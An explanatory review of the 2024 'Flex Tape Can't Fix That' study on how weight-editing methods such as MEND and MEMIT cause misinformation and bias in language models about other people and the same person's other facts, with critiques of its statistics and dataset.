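# Bias and Misinformation in Language Models After Factual Edits: The "Flex Tape Can't Fix That" Study

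## How a fact is edited and how edits are usually checked

Model editing means changing a single fact in a trained language model by altering its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A developer might use it to correct a wrong birthplace or update an old model without retraining it. Researchers have developed several editing methods since 2020, and they have long known that an edit can alter facts it was not meant to change. In *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024) asked whether these unintended changes harm some groups of people more than others.

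The facts a language model learns become outdated. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model from 2019 that might still rank Theresa May above Boris Johnson as British prime minister. Editing methods are needed because the model has no table of facts to correct. It stores each fact across many weights, and each weight affects many facts.

Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, found it impractical to make small changes by correcting the training text and training again. Somebody would have to find every passage that states the old fact in a huge body of unstructured text, and training from scratch costs too much. The result could still disappoint, because the retrained model would know the new fact only about as well as it knows facts in general.

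Work on editing treats a fact as three parts: a subject, a property and a value. In "the mother tongue of Barack Obama is English", the subject is Barack Obama, the property is native language and the value is English. A factual edit replaces the value and keeps the subject and property. Halevy and colleagues give the example of changing Thomas Joannes Stieltjes's native language from Dutch to English.

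### Three ways to change the weights

Constrained fine-tuning (FT) is the simplest of the three methods in the study. Fine-tuning means further training on a small amount of new text, here sentences that state the new fact. Without restraint it works too well: Zhu and colleagues found that the model learned the new facts and lost almost all accuracy on the others. Their fix was a limit on how far the weights may move:

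$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x} L(x;\theta)\quad \text{subject to}\quad \lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert\le\delta$$

$\theta_0$ stands for the original weights, $\theta$ for the new ones, $L$ for the training loss on each of the $m$ sentences that state the new facts, and $\delta$ for the limit on how far the weights can move. Zhu and colleagues wanted to limit the damage to other facts, but checking that during training takes a lot of computation, so they limited the distance between the old and new weights instead. They reasoned that a model whose weights have barely moved should behave much as before. If $\delta$ is very small, the edit fails, and if it is too large, the method turns back into plain fine-tuning.

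MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition), the method of Mitchell and colleagues, starts from the gradient that fine-tuning would follow, meaning the direction in which each weight should move to make the new value more likely. A small network, trained beforehand, turns this raw gradient into a more targeted change. Size is the obstacle. For a weight matrix with $d$ rows and $d$ columns the gradient has $d^2$ entries, which is 100 million when $d$ is 10,000. For a single token (a word or piece of a word), however, the gradient is always the product of two vectors, $\delta u^\top$, where $u$ is the input to the layer and $\delta$ is now the gradient of the loss at the layer's output. The editor network therefore has to read and write only $2d$ numbers. It returns altered vectors $\tilde u$ and $\tilde\delta$, and the new weights are

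$$\tilde W = W-\alpha\,\tilde\delta\,\tilde u^\top$$

with a learned step size $\alpha$ for each layer. When the edit spans several tokens, MEND adds up their products.

The editor network learns from practice edits. Each training step uses an edit, a rephrasing of it and an unrelated question. The loss rises if the edited model gives the new value little probability on the rephrasing, or if its answers to the unrelated question differ from the original model's. But Mitchell and colleagues drew the unrelated questions at random. Testing a question about a footballer's team, for example, does little to prevent an edit from damaging the model's answers about people who closely resemble the edit's subject.

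MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), computes the weight change directly. It is based on a theory of where a transformer, the standard design for language models, stores facts. Some layers of a transformer pass information between words, while others, the feed-forward layers, process each word's representation separately. According to the theory, a weight matrix in a feed-forward layer works as a store of keys and values. The matrix takes in a key, which is a vector that encodes the subject, and outputs a value, which is a vector that carries the model's stored information about that subject. This report calls the output vector a memory, another of the paper's terms, to avoid confusion with the value of a fact.

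To find which layers to edit, Meng and colleagues garbled the subject's name inside the model, then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, this pointed to layers 3 to 8. To make an edit, MEMIT first uses optimization to find an internal state in layer 8, at the end of the subject's name, that would make the model produce the new value. It then changes the weights layer by layer, starting at layer 3, so that the model produces that state. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required shift, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8.

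In each layer the change to the weights is

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^\top\left(C_0+K_1K_1^\top\right)^{-1},\qquad R=M_1-W_0K_1$$

- $W_0$ is the layer's old weight matrix, and $W_0+\Delta$ the new one.
- $K_1$ holds the keys of the edited subjects, one per column, and $M_1$ the memories that the layer should return for them.
- $R$ is the gap between those memories and what the old weights return.
- $C_0=K_0K_0^\top$ summarizes the keys $K_0$ already in use. Nobody has a list of these, so MEMIT estimates $C_0$ from a sample of inputs to the layer and multiplies the average by a constant, typically 15,000, that sets how heavily old associations weigh against new ones.

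MEMIT minimizes the total squared error over the old and new pairs together. It therefore penalizes changes to the layer's output for old keys, not the size of $\Delta$ itself, so the common description of MEMIT as finding the smallest change that adds the new pairs is slightly inaccurate. Because the total is summed over every pair in the store, the error on one person's facts can be sizeable while the total stays small.

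In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) had earlier built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which writes one fact into one layer. ROME forces the layer to return the new memory exactly. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that MEMIT relaxes this requirement to a least-squares fit, which lets it solve for many facts at once.

Researchers still use these older methods. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) applies MEND to models that read medical images, and *CounterMoral* (2026) uses ROME to edit models' moral judgments.

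### What counts as a good edit

Researchers usually check an edited model in three ways. An example from the ROME paper illustrates all three. The edit changes Pierre Curie's field of work from physics to medicine in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights.

Success, also known as efficacy or reliability, means that the model now prefers medicine when it completes a sentence about Curie's area of work. Generalization means that it also does so when the wording changes. Constrained fine-tuning failed this test. When a prompt began "My favorite scientist is Pierre Curie", the edited model still wrote about the discovery of radium. Specificity, or locality, is how well the model preserves facts that the edit should not change. After a MEND edit to Curie, the model also placed Robert Millikan, another physicist, in medicine.

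Along with ROME, Meng and colleagues released CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 edits for scoring such cases in bulk. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) notes that the new value is always false. True corrections can make the edit too easy, because the model may already assign them a fairly high probability. CounterFact counts an edit as a success if the new value becomes more probable than the true one, and it applies the same comparison to rephrased prompts. To measure specificity, it uses "neighbors", other subjects for which the edit's old value is true, and counts how often the model still ranks that value above the new one.

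The table gives these scores for GPT-J, in percent. The MEMIT figures come from the MEMIT paper and the rest from the ROME paper.

| Method | Success | Rephrased prompts | Neighbors kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| FT, one edit at a time | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| MEND, one edit at a time | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| ROME, one edit at a time | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
| MEMIT, 10,000 edits at once | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

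The top row shows that unedited GPT-J ranks the wrong value above the right one for about 17 neighbors in 100, so 83 is the realistic ceiling for the other rows. FT scores slightly below that ceiling on neighbors but generalizes badly, while MEND scores far below it. MEMIT scores about ten points below it, but after 10,000 edits, far more than the other methods made.

Halevy and colleagues object that specificity is an average that counts every unwanted change equally. Suppose two edited models each preserve 75 percent of neighboring facts, but one model's errors are spread evenly across groups while the other's are mostly about African subjects. Both models get the same score, even though the second has become worse at describing one group in particular. The test subjects in CounterFact make this harder to detect because they are mostly white men, so an average over them is weak evidence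 about anyone else. According to Halevy and colleagues, nobody had yet broken the usual scores down by demographic group.

### The study and its dataset

Karina Halevy, Anna Sotnikova, Badr AlKhamissi, Syrielle Montariol and Antoine Bosselut did the study at the École polytechnique fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) in Switzerland. Halevy was also at Carnegie Mellon University and Sotnikova at the University of Maryland. Bosselut had earlier helped develop MEND, so the study partly tests his own method.

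Halevy and colleagues posted the first version of the paper on 29 February 2024, with experiments on GPT-J alone. A revision in June added four models with about 7 billion weights each: Meta's Llama 2 and its chat version, and Mistral's 7B model and its instruction-following version. They presented the paper in November 2024 in Miami at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing.

The study tested FT, MEND and MEMIT. It did not test ROME, although summaries sometimes list it. All three methods were used on GPT-J, but the other four models were edited only with MEMIT, which the team judged the most effective. The findings about FT and MEND therefore come only from GPT-J.

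Halevy and colleagues built a dataset for their tests, Seesaw-CF, of 3,516 edits to facts about people. The edits concern five properties: field of work, native language, country of citizenship, gender and place of birth. The team chose these partly because real records of them do change or contain mistakes. People switch careers and emigrate, transgender people need their gender updated, and a birthplace may be wrong from the start. Most of the edits are artificial, and the team concedes that some, such as those to place of birth, are unrealistic. The starting pairs of old and new values came from CounterFact. Wikidata, a free database maintained by volunteers, supplied the possible values for each property, the other people to test, and the gender and ethnic group data used to break down the results.

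Seesaw-CF contains three kinds of test:

- Cross-subject completion checks whether an edit to one person changes the model's confidence in the same property of other people.
- Cross-property completion checks whether an edit to one property of a person, such as gender, changes the model's answer about another property of that person, such as field of work.
- Open-ended description has the model write freely about the edited person, so that readers can look for prejudice and invention in the text.

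The headline count of edits probably includes many edits more than once. It is the sum of 2,108 edits with cross-subject tests and 2,266 with cross-property tests, minus the 858 that have both. The 2,266 is a sum over eight pairs of edited and tested properties, and citizenship is the edited property in three of those pairs, with 282 cases each time. The 734,620 fill-in prompts in the cross-subject tests are spread unevenly across properties, with 57 percent on field of work and only 4 percent on gender.

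The dataset's coverage is weakest for geography. Of the 90 values for citizenship, 77 are European, six are Asian and two are African. Of the 232 values for place of birth, 173 are in Europe, one is in Africa and one is in South America. The people in the tests are more varied, because the team assigned them to regions by ethnic group rather than birthplace. Still, the dataset can show very little about what happens when an edit changes someone's birthplace to a place in Africa.

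## Testing what the model says about other people

Editing a fact about one person should not change what the model says about anyone else. The cross-subject test in Seesaw-CF checks this for the property that was edited. For example, after changing Stieltjes's native language from Dutch to English, Halevy and colleagues prompt the model with "The mother tongue of Barack Obama is". The correct answer is English, the edit's new value, which they compare with the old value, Dutch.

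### How the score works

For each prompt, the researchers take the probability that the model gives to each of the two values and subtract one from the other:

$$D = P(\text{new value}) - P(\text{old value})$$

Everyone in the test truly holds the new value, so a higher $D$ means more confidence in the right answer. The confidence change is $D$ in the edited model minus $D$ in the original:

$$D_d = D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}}$$

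In an invented example, the model gives English a probability of 0.60 for Obama and Dutch 0.05 before the edit, so $D$ is 0.55. After the edit, English has 0.50 and Dutch 0.09, so $D$ is 0.41 and $D_d$ is −0.14. The edited model still gives English a much higher probability than Dutch. A negative $D_d$ means that the right answer's lead has shrunk, but the model may still get the answer right.

Halevy and colleagues use the change in $D$, rather than $D$ itself, to exclude errors that the model already made before the edit. The drawback is that this can understate the damage for people about whom the model had learned little. If the model gave the right answer a probability of only 0.03 before the edit, even a very damaging edit may produce a small $D_d$. The results by group list only the changes, so a small loss could mean either that the edit did little harm or that the model had learned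 little before it.

For each edit, the team searched Wikidata for up to 100 men and 100 women who share the new value, then put their names into sentence templates. Field of work supplies more than half of all the prompts because it has at least ten templates, while native language has two. The team produced about 1,200 prompts about other people for each person whose field of work they edited, compared with about 230 for each language edit.

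The team took gender from Wikidata and compared only men and women, leaving out non-binary people for reasons of statistical significance. For race and region, they assigned each Wikidata "ethnic group" label to a race and to a region of origin, which they looked up on Wikipedia. The results cover six racial groups (Black, white, Jewish, East Asian, South Asian and Latine) and seven regions. Each group's score is the average $D_d$ over the prompts about its members.

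### Results for GPT-J

The table gives the average confidence change by region for the edits that did the most damage in GPT-J. An asterisk marks a decrease that differs significantly from zero, and a dash means the dataset had no people to test.

| Edit and method | North America | Western Europe | Eastern Europe | Middle East | East Asia | South Asia | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
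| Citizenship, MEND | −0.02* | −0.03 | +0.06 | +0.06 | −0.28* | – | −0.20* |
| Language, FT | −0.05* | −0.04* | −0.03* | −0.06* | 0.00 | −0.07* | −0.01* |
| Language, MEMIT | −0.04* | −0.08* | −0.06* | −0.07* | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| Birthplace, FT | −0.11* | −0.13* | −0.08* | – | −0.05 | – | −0.05 |
| Birthplace, MEND | −0.15* | −0.14* | −0.10* | – | −0.06 | – | −0.09 |

MEND's citizenship edits produced the largest losses in the study, for East Asian and African subjects. The pattern by race looks similar, with changes of −0.22 for East Asian subjects, −0.10 for Black subjects and −0.03 for white subjects.

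Other edits did not follow this pattern. When MEMIT changed someone's native language, the model became less confident about Western Europeans and people from the Middle East, and slightly more confident about Africans. Birthplace edits lowered confidence most for North Americans and Western Europeans. For white subjects, confidence fell by 0.12 after FT edits to birthplace and 0.15 after MEND edits, compared with 0.10 and 0.13 for Black subjects and only 0.03 and 0.01 for East Asian subjects.

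MEMIT's edits to birthplace raised confidence in every group. For field of work, confidence hardly changed with any method, with average changes by region between −0.02 and +0.05.

The edits affected men and women almost equally. Early in the project, the team had noticed that edits often wrongly changed the native language of Black and female subjects, which prompted them to look more closely. In the final results for GPT-J, FT's language edits lowered the score by 0.038 for men and 0.033 for women. The largest gap between the sexes is 0.013 across all methods and the four properties compared.

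### Results for the other four models

The team edited the two Llama 2 models and the two Mistral models only with MEMIT, and the changes were far smaller. Many were 0.001 or less, so the gap between the right and the wrong answer moved by at most a tenth of a percentage point. In the breakdown by race, only one significant decrease in these four models was larger than 0.01, a drop of 0.014 for the birthplaces of Jewish subjects in the instruction-following Mistral model.

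Such small changes can be statistically significant because there are so many prompts. But many of these prompts concern the same person or test the same edited model, so their results are not independent. A t-test that treats them as independent makes the findings look more certain than they are.

The percentages that Halevy and colleagues report for these models are shares of pairs, each made of a group and a property, not shares of people or the size of the drop in confidence. For race, six groups and five properties make 30 pairs, such as Black subjects and native language. The instruction-following Mistral model became significantly less confident in 10 of them, or 33 percent. Four of the 30 pairs contain no people, so the figure is 38 percent of the pairs with data. By gender, the same model became significantly less confident in three of eight pairs, all of them for men.

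The team writes in its discussion that the most bias amplification occurred in Llama 2 and the two Mistral models. This claim is about how many groups and properties were affected, not how badly. For example, MEMIT's language edits reduced confidence about people from the Middle East by 0.07 in GPT-J but by 0.005 in Llama 2.

### Did Asian and African subjects lose most?

In the published abstract, Halevy and colleagues conclude that edited models became "less confident in properties for Asian and African subjects". The paper's first version also named South American subjects. The claim describes MEND's citizenship edits to GPT-J well but summarizes the overall results poorly.

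Each asterisk comes from a test comparing a single group's average change with zero, so the asterisks don't show whether editing harms one group more than another. To show that, the team would have had to compare the groups with each other. In the birthplace results, North America and Europe have asterisks, while East Asia and Africa have none.

The number of significant decreases supports the same conclusion. This table shows the totals for MEMIT across all five models. The last column excludes combinations of model and property for which the dataset had no one to test.

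| Group | Significant decreases | Combinations tested |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 10 | 25 |
| White | 9 | 25 |
| Jewish | 7 | 25 |
| Latine | 3 | 21 |
| East Asian | 2 | 21 |
| South Asian | 2 | 15 |

Black subjects have the most decreases in confidence, but only one more than white subjects, and East Asian subjects have among the fewest. By region, North America and Western Europe have eight decreases each, Africa has four, and East and South Asia have two each. After MEMIT's citizenship edits, two of the newer models became more confident about East Asian subjects, by 0.021 and 0.010.

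The Middle East is the exception, with decreases in seven of 16 combinations, the highest share of any region. MEMIT's language edits reduced confidence about its people in all five models. If "Asian" includes the Middle East, this is the best support for the conclusion outside MEND's citizenship edits, although the drops in the four newer models are only 0.001 to 0.006. The claim about Africa also has some support, because citizenship edits to the two Mistral models reduced confidence about Africans by 0.010 and 0.006.

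Even MEND's large citizenship losses are hard to interpret. After each citizenship edit, the team asked only about citizens of the new country, so an edit that makes someone Japanese is tested on Japanese citizens. The scores for East Asia and North America therefore come largely from different edits. The dataset includes so few Asian and African countries that edits involving a handful of them could account for both large drops. In the first version of the paper, the team also noted that the model stayed confident about North Americans of every race after these edits, which suggests that the country in the edit mattered more than the person's race. Citizens of the affected countries would be worse off either way, but results from so few countries are weak evidence about two continents.

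### Contradictions in the reported results

Halevy and colleagues also write in their discussion that gender edits make the model significantly less sure of other people's gender if those people are Black, Latine, Asian, African or Middle Eastern. This contradicts their own results. In GPT-J, gender edits raised confidence for every racial group with all three methods, by 0.03 to 0.16 with MEMIT and by 0.89 to 0.98 with MEND. The regional results include no African subjects for gender. In the four newer models, the only region with significant decreases is Western Europe. The first version of the paper has a milder claim about gender, that confidence fell slightly for women after FT edits to citizenship and birthplace. This is true, but confidence fell almost as much for men.

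Part of the confusion may come from an error in the version that Halevy and colleagues posted in October 2024, after the conference had accepted the paper. It reports GPT-J's regional results for MEMIT twice, once in a comparison of editing methods and once in a comparison of models, and nearly all the signs differ for citizenship, gender and birthplace. Citizenship edits raise confidence about Africans by 0.11 in the comparison of methods but lower it by 0.11 in the comparison of models. The figures for East Asians are +0.09 and −0.09.

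The comparison of methods is probably the correct one, because the results by race and by gender also show MEMIT mostly raising GPT-J's confidence for these properties. The large negative numbers in the comparison of models have no asterisks, although some much smaller decreases do, and the team's count of significant decreases leaves them out. A reader who relied on the comparison of models would think MEMIT edits greatly lowered confidence about East Asians and Africans, when they probably raised it.

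### What the test cannot detect

The cross-subject test can miss one of the most common side effects of editing. After an edit makes a new value more likely for one person, the model may start giving that value for other people too. The test covers only people for whom the new value is correct, so this side effect improves the score.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the edit to Stieltjes makes the model call everyone a native English speaker. For Obama, the probability of English rises from 0.60 to 0.95 and that of Dutch falls from 0.05 to 0.01. $D$ rises from 0.55 to 0.94, so $D_d$ is +0.39 and the edit passes. The edit also raises the probability of English from 0.10 to 0.90 for Vincent van Gogh, who was Dutch, but the test does not include him.

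The neighbor prompts that Meng and colleagues built for CounterFact would catch this error because they are about subjects that hold the old value. Van Gogh would qualify as a neighbor, and the edited model would fail the prompts about him. But these prompts would not reveal a loss of confidence about Obama, so a thorough check also needs to test for that.

Halevy and colleagues tested people who already hold the new value because a real change to an old value may rightly apply to others who share it. If a country changes its name, for example, an edit to one citizen's nationality should carry over to the rest. Facts about people who already hold the new value have no such reason to change, so a loss of confidence in those facts is more clearly an error. This reasoning makes sense for real updates, but most edits in Seesaw-CF are artificial. A false claim about Stieltjes's native language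 is no reason to change what the model says about the native language of any other Dutch speaker.

The omission matters most for MEND, which often spreads the new value to neighbors. Meng and colleagues found that, for neighbors, the old value led the new one by an average of 7.3 percentage points in unedited GPT-J and 6.8 points after constrained fine-tuning. After MEND edits, the new value led by an average of 6.0 points.

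MEND's scores of about +0.9 for gender may have the same cause. $D$ cannot exceed 1, so unless the original model preferred the wrong gender, the edited model must be almost certain of the new value. When an edit changes a man's gender to female, the test covers only women, so a model that now answers "female" for everyone would score very well. The cause could also be harmless. The original model may have spread its probability over many ways of finishing the sentence, while the edited model may answer with just "male" or "female", whichever is correct. Asking about men after the same edit would show which explanation is right.

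## Testing the same person's other facts and descriptions

Editing one fact about a person may damage what the model has learned about that person, even if it leaves other people's facts alone. To check for this, Halevy and colleagues edit one property of a person and then test another. For example, after changing the physicist Lee Alvin DuBridge's gender from male to female, they give the model the words "Lee Alvin DuBridge's field of work is" and look at which field it ranks first. The edit doesn't change the right answer.

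Some facts about a person should change together. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) lists, for each property, the others that depend on it. For example, if an edit changes who someone's mother is, their siblings, aunts and uncles may change too. Everything outside that list should stay the same. Field of work does not depend in this way on gender, birthplace or citizenship, so it is an error if editing one of those changes it. It is less clear whether birthplace should stay the same after a citizenship edit, because a person with Japanese citizenship is less likely to have been born in Lyon.

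### How the cross-property test works

The cross-property test compares the true value with every value the dataset has for that property (219 fields of work, 90 citizenships or 232 places of birth), whereas the confidence change used for other people compares only two values. The researchers put each candidate into the sentence and use the model to compute the probability of the whole sentence. The model is correct about a person only if the sentence with the true value is the most probable. Random guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.005 for field of work and 0.01 for citizenship.

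The edits are deliberately drastic. A gender edit changes male to female or the reverse. For field of work, the team sorted the candidate fields into science, social science, humanities and arts, and drew the new field from an area other than the person's own. New citizenships and birthplaces come from a different continent.

The table shows GPT-J's accuracy before and after each kind of edit. The unedited scores for field of work differ because each kind of edit has its own set of people.

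| Edited property | Tested property | No edit | FT | MEND | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Work | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Birthplace | Work | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Citizenship | Work | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Work | Citizenship | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Work | Gender | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Citizenship | Gender | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Birthplace | Gender | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

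Gender edits did the most damage to field of work with all three methods. Across the dataset's 290 gender edits, GPT-J ranked the right field first for about 69 people before editing, about 21 after MEMIT and about five after MEND. Constrained fine-tuning did much less harm. Its effect on citizenship after work edits was about three people in 279, which could easily be chance. But it often failed to carry the edit into the model's text, so some of its apparent safety may come from weak edits.

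Even the unedited model got the field wrong for at least three people in four, so the losses from editing fall on the minority whose field GPT-J had ranked first. Some of the unedited model's wrong answers were probably close, because 119 of the 219 fields are sciences and the test gives no credit for a related field.

The three rows for gender are not very informative. There are only two candidates, the model's accuracy starts at or near 100 percent, and most of the people whose facts were edited are men, so a model that always answered "male" would also score well. An eighth pair, birthplace after citizenship edits, is also uninformative because GPT-J's accuracy on it seems to have been close to zero before any edit, leaving almost no room for it to fall. The averages in the first version of the paper come out right only if the starting accuracy was that low.

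### Stereotype or general damage?

These results are good evidence of misinformation. If a model had DuBridge's field right before the edit and has it wrong afterwards, it will mislead anyone who asks, whatever the cause. The results are much weaker evidence of bias, because accuracy doesn't show what the wrong answers were. A stereotype about women might explain a change from physics to dance, but it would be hard to argue that it explains a change from physics to chemistry. The team's own sorting of the fields could be used to check for stereotyping, by counting how many scientists end up in the arts after an edit from male to female and comparing this with edits from female to male.

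The scores are also averages over all the people whose facts were edited, so they cannot show whether editing a fact about a Black woman does more harm than making the same edit for a white man.

The study also lacks a neutral edit, meaning a change to a fact about the same person that has no link to gender or origin, such as where a scientist is buried. If such an edit lowered accuracy on field of work as much as a gender edit does, the cause would be general damage to what the model has stored about that person. If it lowered accuracy much less, an association between gender and occupation would be a better explanation.

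Of the study's edits, changing a person's field of work is the closest to neutral. With MEMIT, work edits cut accuracy on citizenship by 28 percent of its starting value, and citizenship edits cut accuracy on work by 26 percent. With MEND, the cuts were 60 and 55 percent. Citizenship edits therefore did slightly less damage than work edits, whereas one would expect them to do more if demographic edits were especially harmful. The comparison doesn't rule out stereotypes as a cause, since they link some occupations with some countries.

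Wang, Tang and colleagues' *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) comes closer to the missing control. They made single edits to GPT-J, using 1,683 factual statements about many kinds of subjects, and then asked about an unrelated property of the same subject. For example, after an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to New York, they asked about the tower's color. Before editing, the model ranked the true answer above the edit's new value in 79.7 percent of tests. This fell to 17.4 percent after MEMIT edits and 11.9 percent after ROME edits. The edited model tended to give the new value whatever the question about the subject, so it might give "New York" as the tower's color. Scores for neighboring subjects hardly changed.

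So an edit can damage a subject's other facts even where no demographic stereotype could be involved. The comparison is imperfect, because Wang and colleagues count how often the model ranks the edit's new value above the true answer. In the cross-property test, "female" is not among the candidates for field of work, so the model must have ranked another field above the right one. Their result makes general damage the more likely explanation for a good part of the losses in Seesaw-CF, but it doesn't show how large a part.

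Gender edits still stand out. With MEMIT, they cut accuracy on work by 70 percent, compared with 44 percent for birthplace edits. A link between gender and occupation would explain this, but so might the model's confidence before editing. The unedited model was almost certain of people's gender and hardly ever ranked the right birthplace first. Changing a fact that the model is sure of may take a larger change to the weights, which would do more damage to other facts. To separate the two explanations, gender edits would have to be compared with neutral edits to facts that the model is equally sure of.

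### Letting the edited model write

Fill-in tests can't detect an insulting or absurd description, so Halevy and colleagues also had the models write freely before and after each edit. Some prompts were open-ended, such as "[Subject] is", while others steered toward a property, such as "[Subject] is known for". The models continued each prompt five times, for up to 100 tokens each time, which produced 59,520 pairs of texts.

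The researchers read a separate set of texts and listed seven flaws: sexism, xenophobia, racism, classism, Anglo-centrism, unprompted religion and unprompted conservatism. Three volunteers based in the United States, whom the team describes as experts, then rated 252 pairs of GPT-J texts from before and after MEMIT edits. The team chose MEMIT because FT often left the edit out of the text and MEND often made the text incoherent. Of the pairs, 91 came from citizenship edits, 87 from work edits and 74 from gender edits. For each flaw, a rater gave +1 if it was more present after the edit, −1 if it was more present before, and 0 for no difference.

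To cover all 59,520 pairs, the team had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, do the same task. In the table, an asterisk marks a human score that differs significantly from zero. Halevy and colleagues report that all of GPT-3.5's scores are significant.

| Flaw | People: gender edits | People: citizenship edits | People: work edits | People: all three | GPT-3.5: all MEMIT edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | +0.509* | +0.004 | +0.027 | +0.160* | +0.005 |
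| Xenophobia | −0.009 | +0.172* | −0.008 | +0.057* | +0.192 |
| Religion | −0.005 | +0.081* | +0.023 | +0.036* | −0.040 |
| Racism | −0.014 | +0.059* | +0.004 | +0.019* | +0.005 |
| Classism | +0.005 | +0.051* | −0.004 | +0.019* | −0.060 |
| Anglo-centrism | 0.000 | −0.011 | −0.061 | −0.025 | −0.092 |
| Conservatism | −0.009 | +0.018 | −0.031 | −0.007 | +0.010 |

The largest effect by far is the rise in sexism after gender edits. Three raters each compared 74 pairs of texts, giving 222 ratings. Ratings of more sexism after the edit outnumbered ratings of less by 113. GPT-J began its description of the physicist Arthur Leonard Schawlow by calling him "a female cat" after his gender was changed to female. The raters noticed that the model often described people as animals or objects after such edits. Halevy and colleagues warn that this could lead to dehumanizing text about transgender women,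 whose records would need this kind of edit.

Citizenship edits had smaller effects, but on more kinds of flaws. Xenophobia rose most, with a surplus of 47 ratings out of 273. The surplus was 16 ratings for racism and 14 for classism, which could come from as few as six and five texts, respectively, if all three raters agreed each time. The raters also noticed that edits that changed a person's nationality to stateless tended to fill the text with references to the persecution of Jews. After one such edit, GPT-J described Josias Simmler, a 16th-century Swiss theologian, as a former guard at Auschwitz.

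Edits to a person's field of work didn't significantly change any of the seven flaws, which is evidence against MEMIT making all text more prejudiced. The damage depends on the new value, but this doesn't show whether the edit created the prejudice.

### Why the two sets of scores disagree

GPT-3.5's score for sexism is only +0.005, and its scores for religion and classism have the opposite sign from the human ones, partly because GPT-3.5's figures pool every kind of edit. Only about 8 percent of the cases in Seesaw-CF are gender edits. If the texts follow the same proportions, even a strong effect of 0.509 would shrink to about 0.04 in the average, which is still eight times GPT-3.5's score for sexism.

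GPT-3.5 seems to have hardly ever detected sexism. Its average sexism score for FT edits is −0.0004, which Halevy and colleagues also report as significant. An average so close to zero can be significant only if the scores almost never vary, so GPT-3.5 must have given more than 99% of the pairs a score of 0.

The team compared GPT-3.5's answers with those of three human raters and found it 84 to 99 percent accurate, depending on the flaw. But they counted an answer as correct if it matched any one of the raters. Most flaws were absent from most texts, so a program that always answered 0, meaning the flaw was absent, would also have done well.

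The definitions of religious bias and classism differ as well. Human raters looked for invented or stereotyped religious content, while GPT-3.5 had to flag any mention of religion. Human raters were told that classism meant linking certain countries with high-class occupations or speaking badly of the poor, while GPT-3.5 had to flag any mention of the subject's social origin. The scores may therefore have opposite signs because they measure different features of the text. Sexism and xenophobia were defined the same way in both sets of instructions, and both sets of scores show a clear rise only for xenophobia.

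### Did editing create the prejudice?

Most of the gender edits in the human sample went from male to female, and most of the citizenship edits went from a European country to an Asian, Middle Eastern or African one. The dataset's design made this likely, because most of its subjects are men and a European's new citizenship had to come from outside Europe. That left only 13 of the 90 values to choose from, eight of them Asian or African.

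The text written before the edit therefore usually describes a European man, while the text written after it describes a woman or someone from another part of the world. If GPT-J already wrote worse things about women than about men, the sexism score would rise even if the edit only changed the person's gender, because the edit would have exposed an existing prejudice. To show that editing amplifies bias, one would need to find that the edited model writes worse things about a woman than the original model does.

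The definitions add to this problem. The definition of sexism covers only negative statements about women, linking women with certain professions, such as acting, and dwelling on their family life. A description of a male actor can hardly meet it, but the same description with the gender changed might. Most of the examples of racism concern Asians, and one is the assumption that an Asian person can't have been born in Europe or the United States. If an edit makes a Frenchman Chinese and the model then places his birth in Beijing, the output could count as racist, although it may simply be a natural inference from the edit.

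Ordinary prejudice doesn't easily explain why the model turned Schawlow into a cat, since a model is unlikely to describe real female physicists that way. Sexism could still be the cause, but so could the wording of the new value. English speakers usually call a person a woman and use "female" before the name of an animal, so "female" may have pulled the text toward animals. The result is just as degrading for the person described, but if the wording is the cause, editing the value to "woman" might prevent it.

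Reverse edits, such as changing female physicists to male and Asian citizens to European, would help to separate these explanations. If the original model's prejudice causes the scores, sexism and xenophobia should fall after these edits by about as much as they rose in the study. If editing itself damages the text, the descriptions should get worse whichever way the edit goes, and the model would describe some women as male cats. To record this, the raters would need a definition of sexism that also covers demeaning statements about men.

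A second control is unedited text about real women in the same field. The team could compare GPT-J's description of Schawlow after his gender is edited to female with the original model's descriptions of female physicists of similar fame. Any additional sexism in the edited text would come from the edit. The same comparison would work for citizenship, for instance between a mathematician whose citizenship is edited to Chinese and mathematicians who are Chinese.

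The ratings need better safeguards. The raters knew which text came from the edited model and which fact the team had changed. A rater who has just read that a man's gender is now female, and who is checking for sexism among other flaws, may find it more readily in the edited model's text. All three raters agreed on 79 percent of pairs for sexism and 93 percent for racism, but these figures are not corrected for chance. If each rater gave 0 to a random 95 percent of pairs, all three would still agree on about 86 percent. A chance-corrected measure would show how much of the agreement reflects shared judgment.

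There are also 21 combinations of flaw and edited property. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about one would be significant by chance, in one direction or the other, whereas five were. The large scores for sexism and xenophobia are unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller ones for racism and classism are less certain.

In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) built a stricter procedure for comparing a model with its altered version, and they have used it on text from a model edited with ROME. One language model proposes a difference between the two versions. A second scores new responses one at a time against that description, without information about which version produced them. A proposed difference counts only if the scores separate the two versions after a correction for the number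 of differences tested.

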